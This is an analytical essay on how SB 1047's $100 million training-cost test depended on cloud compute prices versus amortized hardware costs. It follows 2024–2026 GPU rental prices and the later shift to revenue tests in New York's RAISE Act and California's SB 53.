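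Estimates for Llama 3.1-405B show that the choice of rental price can matter as much as the choice of method. Patel and Nishball put the cost of its main training at $29.1 million, using their price of $1.42 per chip-hour and a benchmark utilization of 54 percent. Meta's actual utilization was 41 percent, which implies about 26 million chip-hours. At that count, Stanford HAI's $170 million estimate works out to roughly $6.50 per chip-hour, well above the usual H100 prices of mid-2024. The same chip-hours would have cost about $61 million at $2.35 each, so a developer applying SB 1047 could not simply have copied a published cloud estimate.

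xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, after the veto, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 operations. The choice of method would have mattered for models just above that threshold. On the H100 assumptions used above, even the lowest amortized estimate, including electricity, passes $100 million at about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations and $490 million, would have met both the compute and cost conditions by either method.

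Grok 4 is also the newest model in Epoch AI's cost table, and in 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run. This probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, so outsiders can only roughly estimate what a run costs. Company totals give some idea of the scale of spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That total covers much more than one training run, but $100 million is about 1 percent of it.

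### What the cluster and the whole project cost

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortized cost of the run. The two figures differ because the run used the cluster for only a small part of its useful life.

Acquisition cost is the capital a developer needs to own its cluster. It is a poor measure of a model because it depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish training. The example run needs about 32,500 H100s to finish in 90 days, which cost $1.3 billion at $40,000 each. Half as many chips could do the same work in 180 days, for $650 million.

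Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including staff and experiments. Pay for research and engineering staff, including equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent, and energy for the remaining 2 to 6 percent. These figures include computing for both the experiments and the final training run, and the experiments typically use more of it.

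For GPT-4, the amortized hardware cost of the whole project comes to $90 million instead of $40 million. If hardware was 47 to 64 percent of the total, the project cost roughly $140 million to $190 million. That total may explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Stanford HAI quotes his remark beside its own estimate of $79 million.

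Final training runs make up an even smaller share of spending across a whole company. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. SB 1047's cost test would have excluded most of the rest. Denain and Wu value the final runs at rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so they in effect use the cloud-price method.

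### The two methods as legal tests

Cottier and colleagues recommend amortization for frontier models wherever the data allow it, because it comes closer to what large developers pay. That is good advice for economists, but a legislature has other concerns, starting with whether the law treats two companies that do the same thing equally.

Cloud prices give the same figure for a training run whether a company rents its chips or owns them. Suppose that one company rents chips for the example run at $2.35 an hour and another uses its own new chips, bought at $31,250 each. A test based on each company's own costs would put the renter at $165 million and the owner at less than $100 million, so only the renter would have SB 1047's duties. This would be perverse, because the test is meant to spare startups and the owner, which could afford to buy a cluster, is quite likely the larger firm.

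A law could avoid this by using amortized cost for renters too, but then a renter would need to know what its provider had paid for the chips. Rental prices are easier to find. The study's database contains 90 rental prices but only 52 purchase prices, and TPUs have no purchase price. Regulators could have asked Google for its costs, but they would have had to decide how much of the design cost to assign to each chip.

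Amortization also gives a company more ways to influence the calculated cost. The company would have to decide the purchase price, the chips' age, how fast they lose value and who bears the cost of idle time. In the table above, making the chips one year older moves the $40,000 case from above $100 million to below it. The law could fix a depreciation rate, but the H100's resale prices suggest that a fixed rate can be badly wrong. Under the cloud-price method, companies can still argue over which rental price is the average, but the evidence comes from other companies' transactions.

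Amortized estimates are supposed to be closer to real spending than cloud-price estimates, and for the largest hardware owners they probably are, but there is little direct evidence. Cottier and colleagues found only two models with independent information on both the cost and the computing used. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, which is closer to the cloud estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, the actual cost was perhaps $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortized estimate of a little under $1 million than to the cloud estimate of $2 million. Both models cost far less than SB 1047's $100 million threshold, so they are limited evidence of which method is more accurate for models that large.

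The bill's fines also depended on cloud prices. In the final text on AGORA, the maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the value of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The penalty applied to violations from 2026 onward that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model like Grok 4, the maximum penalties would have been about $49 million and $147 million.

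Mowshowitz welcomed this valuation in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* as a guard against creative accounting. A company facing a fine of up to 30 percent of a model's cost has a strong incentive to understate that cost. It could assign the cost of expensive chips to another project, or buy computing from a related company at below-market prices. Neither would have reduced the fine under the bill, which based it on how much computing the developer had used and the market price of that computing.

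This protection also means that an owner could be fined on money it never spent. For the example run, the $16.5 million maximum for a first violation would have been about $9 million to $10 million if the law had used the amortized cost of new chips at $31,250. I think the higher maximum is defensible for a penalty, because the harm a model does doesn't depend on the price its developer paid for the chips.

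## How the test shifts with compute prices, and what later laws used instead

SB 1047's second condition was in dollars, so a change in the price of computing also changed how large a model had to be before the bill applied to it. The two conditions can be combined into a single number of operations, the effective compute threshold:

effective compute threshold = the larger of 10^26 and (dollar figure ÷ price per chip-hour × operations per chip-hour)

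The second quantity is the number of operations $100 million buys. An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7.1 × 10^25 operations. Every training run above 10^26 operations then costs more than $100 million, so the compute threshold decides which models are covered. At $1 an hour, the same money buys 1.42 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would exceed the compute threshold but cost less than $100 million, so it would not be covered. The cost test decides coverage when the price is below the break-even point of $1.42 an hour.

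Below the break-even price, the effective threshold rises without limit as the price falls, reaching 2.8 × 10^26 operations at 50 cents an hour. Above that price, it stays at 10^26. The cost test could therefore only shrink the group of covered models.

The inflation adjustment would also have raised the effective threshold. With 3 percent inflation, the first adjustment would have raised the dollar figure to $103 million and the break-even price to about $1.47. Ten adjustments would have brought the figure to $134 million, raising the effective threshold by a third once the cost test determined which models were covered. Cheaper computing could have a much larger effect. In their depreciation rate, Cottier and colleagues assume that new chips offer about 38 percent more computing per dollar each year, which compounds to a factor of 25 over ten years.

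### Rental prices from 2024 to 2026

SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 contract prices fell by more than a third between early 2024 and October 2025, then recovered most of the loss by March 2026. For later dates, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, gives prices from the compute-trading platform Ornn. The October figure comes from a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These indexes measure somewhat different things, so the size of the jump between March and September is approximate.

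The table assumes 40 percent utilization and, for 2026, a dollar figure of $103 million.

| Date | H100 price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Cost of 10^26 operations, 8-bit | Deciding condition, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $175–217 million | $88–109 million | Either, depending on the price |
| Second quarter 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $154–175 million | $77–88 million | Cost test |
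| Fourth quarter 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $133–147 million | $67–74 million | Cost test |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $102–137 million | $51–68 million | Cost test |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $140–189 million | $70–95 million | Cost test |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | $230 million | $115 million | Compute threshold |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $192 million | $96 million | Cost test |

For 16-bit training, the compute threshold determined whether a model was covered at every one of these dates, though at the low end of the October 2025 range the margin was only $2 million. The 8-bit column depends on an efficiency far higher than DeepSeek, for example, achieved.

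The typical one-year contract to rent an H100 recovered from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Coding agents and image and video generators were using far more computing power, and expensive memory chips had driven up server prices, which led some companies to delay or abandon new clusters. According to SemiAnalysis, the usual forecast before late 2025 was that H100 rents would drop considerably as Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, became available.

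The choice of index would have mattered a good deal that winter, because contract prices rose by almost 40 percent while SemiAnalysis' own composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. On-demand H100s also sold out in February, which makes their market price hard to determine.

Blackwell prices moved much further. The B200's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. With a $103 million threshold, the break-even price is about $3.34 per chip-hour. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported Ornn's spring prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the November figure, which is an implied price.

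| Date | B200 price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $2.31 | $71 million | Cost test |
| Late April 2026 | $4.95 | $153 million | Compute threshold |
| Early September 2026 | $6.75 | $208 million | Compute threshold |
| 28 November 2026 | $9.52 | $294 million | Compute threshold |

In early March, a training run on B200s needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered, but six weeks later it needed only 10^26. The March figure is based on a spot price, so the change for a large cluster was probably smaller.

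### Whether the cost test weakened the bill

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz complained that a law that had strengthened over time would now weaken instead. With the benchmark route gone, the largest uncovered model would grow more capable because $100 million would buy more operations and better methods would get more out of each one. Only the first effect comes from the cost test.

Mowshowitz expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million during 2024. For 16-bit training on H100s, it did not fall that far in 2024, and at contract prices it has not done so since. The prediction holds only for 8-bit training at Clark's efficiency, in which case the cost was already below $100 million when Mowshowitz wrote. He was right about the general direction of the cost until October 2025 and wrong for most of the following year. A long decline is still possible. If computing per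 dollar improved at Cottier and colleagues' rate from November 2026 on, the cost test would start to determine which models trained on B200s were covered after about three years.

Mowshowitz also conceded that the change might not matter much in practice, because the biggest developers would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model, and anyone training a $100 million model in 2026 would be following someone else's larger one.

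A commenter on the essay developed that thought into a defense of the amendment. The commenter argued that if capability rises fairly reliably with spending, the first dangerous model should be very expensive, unless it arrives very soon or follows a sudden advance in algorithms. The bill would cover an expensive model, and the government would have years to respond before $100 million was enough to build another. The commenter considered an early arrival or a sudden algorithmic advance more worrying but less likely, and thought either would call for a rapid government response anyway.

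This argument works well for the first dangerous model but less well for later ones. A cautious first developer might keep its model behind safeguards, while a later developer might release an equivalent model for anyone to download. The cost test would exempt the later model because the same training would cost less by then. The argument then depends on legislators having acted in the intervening years.

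Opponents who signed R Street Institute's coalition letter objected to the same feature as unfair. They said one company could train a model and face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor training six months later escaped because computing had become cheaper. The bill did allow this, since it fixed the price at the start of each run, but six months was too short an estimate. A 16-bit H100 run of 10^26 operations that began in mid-2024 cost about $165 million, and the same run still cost about $119 million at the typical contract price in October 2025. Prices can also rise. On B200s, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost $86 million at the March 2026 price and $183 million at the late April price, so only the later company would have had duties.

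Engine, a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, feared the opposite, that cheaper computing would bring more companies under the bill. It argued in a letter of 6 August 2024 that the thresholds reflected what was possible at the time, that compute costs would fall, and that "inflation and improvements in compute will not move together" (Engine, 2024). The last point is true, but this divergence protects startups. A company whose training run is worth $60 million at market prices is not covered, whatever the price per chip-hour. If prices halve, it can train a model twice as large for the same money and still not be covered.

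Engine also worried that regulators might raise the thresholds to follow the frontier, or lower them because more could be done with less. It said raising them would affect more entities, but a higher threshold covers fewer models. Lowering them was a real risk for fine-tuning, which had no dollar figure until later that month, but a much smaller risk for original training.

### What the agency could change

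This is because the agency could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost figure. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models turned out to be broadly capable of critical harm, the legislature might have to change the cost figure. The committee also considered a future in which 10^26 models are harmless and developers are training with 10^28 or 10^29 operations. The agency could deal with that alone by raising the compute threshold.

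The agency could narrow the bill freely but had limited power to widen it. If it had been able to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations in March 2026, the cost test would still have excluded 16-bit runs below about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, the amount $103 million bought on H100s at $2.35 an hour. At $1 an hour, lowering the threshold from 10^26 would have had no effect, because $103 million would have bought more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's final text also required a board to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect.

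Leaving the dollar figure to the legislature made the promise to startups credible, but it also meant that correcting the figure would have required a new bill and the governor's signature.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to both conditions. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law that applied only to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense" of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

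This goes further than Mowshowitz's criticism, which accepted 10^26 operations as a starting point. Falling prices would have strengthened Newsom's case by exempting larger models. But the message does not resolve a practical problem with the alternative. Some of SB 1047's duties began before training, when there was no system to evaluate for risks. The main advantage of operations and cost as legal triggers is that a developer can estimate both in advance.

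### New York's version of the cost test

The cloud-price method had a second life in New York. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a "compute cost" above $100 million. The definition of that term in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) clears up several questions that SB 1047 had left open:

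- It counts only the final training run, so experiments and abandoned runs are out.
- It uses prices in the United States, not worldwide.
- It uses "published" market prices, so privately negotiated contracts are out.

Using advertised rates instead of transaction prices makes the figure easier to check and usually higher. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes reported an H100 price of $2.74 an hour on an index of transaction prices and a median advertised rate of $3.53. An 8-bit training run just above 10^26 operations, at 40 percent utilization, would cost about $96 million at the transaction price and $124 million at the advertised rate, so the model would be covered only if the advertised rate were used.

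New York also applied the method to distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. This test set no minimum number of operations, so either a rise or a fall in prices could change which models were covered. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, $5 million bought about 4.2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit training on H100s. By March 2026 it bought 3.0 × 10^24, so smaller distilled models would have been covered.

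The act's duties fell on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on frontier models. Any original frontier model already cost more than $100 million, so the spending requirement mattered only for companies whose only frontier models were distilled from other people's. The act had no inflation adjustment.

The cost condition lasted about three months after Governor Hochul signed the act. She had signed on condition that lawmakers amend it in 2026, and she signed the amended version on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the old article with one that has no compute-cost condition or distillation rule. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model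 trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The new count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Under SB 1047, a model could go uncovered if two companies trained it in turn and neither passed the threshold alone. The new count may close that gap. It is less certain whether the second company would be a "frontier developer", because that definition depends on how much computing power the company has used.

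### Revenue instead of training cost

New York took its revenue test from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025. In early July 2025, the bill defined a large developer by the compute threshold alone. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, announced a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. The stated purpose of this condition was to spare smaller startups, as with SB 1047's cost test, and the committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same revenue figure in its own proposal. The committee's later analysis gives the figure as $500 million.

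The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto came closest to giving a documented reason for not returning to training cost. Its report, which the July analysis quotes, recommends training compute as an easy first filter and considers monetary cost "difficult to calibrate across different developers". That criticism is fair for the spending companies report, but less so for the cloud-price method, which assigns every developer the same price so that their costs are comparable. New York seems to have switched mainly for consistency with California. Both Cooley and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* present the amendment that way, and neither reports an objection to cloud prices.

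Revenue has practical advantages over training cost. The July version of SB 53 directed the Attorney General, when updating the definition, to prefer one that was simple, that developers could apply before training and that outsiders could verify. Last year's revenue is a single number in a company's accounts, while the cost test required a utilization figure, a number format and a choice among price indexes that could differ by a factor of two.

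But the two tests select different companies, as four invented developers show.

| Developer | Operations | Value at cloud prices | Revenue last year | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 3 × 10^26 | $400 million | None | Covered | Basic duties only |
| Fir | 1.2 × 10^26 | $85 million | $20 billion | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| Hazel | 1.2 × 10^26 | $85 million | None | Not covered | Basic duties only |
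| Juniper | 8 × 10^25 | $150 million | $20 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

Elm shows a serious gap in the revenue test. A laboratory with rich investors and no product can train one of the largest models in the world and avoid the heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Even after it starts selling, those duties can't apply until the next calendar year, because the test uses the preceding year's revenue. Fir shows the test's strength, since a giant company can't avoid the duties just because it trained its model when chips were cheap. New York's definition also counts affiliates' revenue, so a parent company gains nothing by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

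Removing the price condition also revives a milder form of Engine's fear. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties whatever its revenue, including publishing a basic transparency report and reporting serious safety incidents. If 10^26 operations one day cost $10 million, many startups will have those duties. SB 1047 would not have covered them, though its duties for covered developers were much heavier.

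California's updating mechanism became weaker between versions. The July version let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but extending the definition to less well-resourced companies required new legislation. In the later version, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on changing the law's scope.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but that both would stand until Congress or a court acted. Neither law now uses the cloud cost of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but it also lets regulators consider other evidence, including the estimated cost of training.
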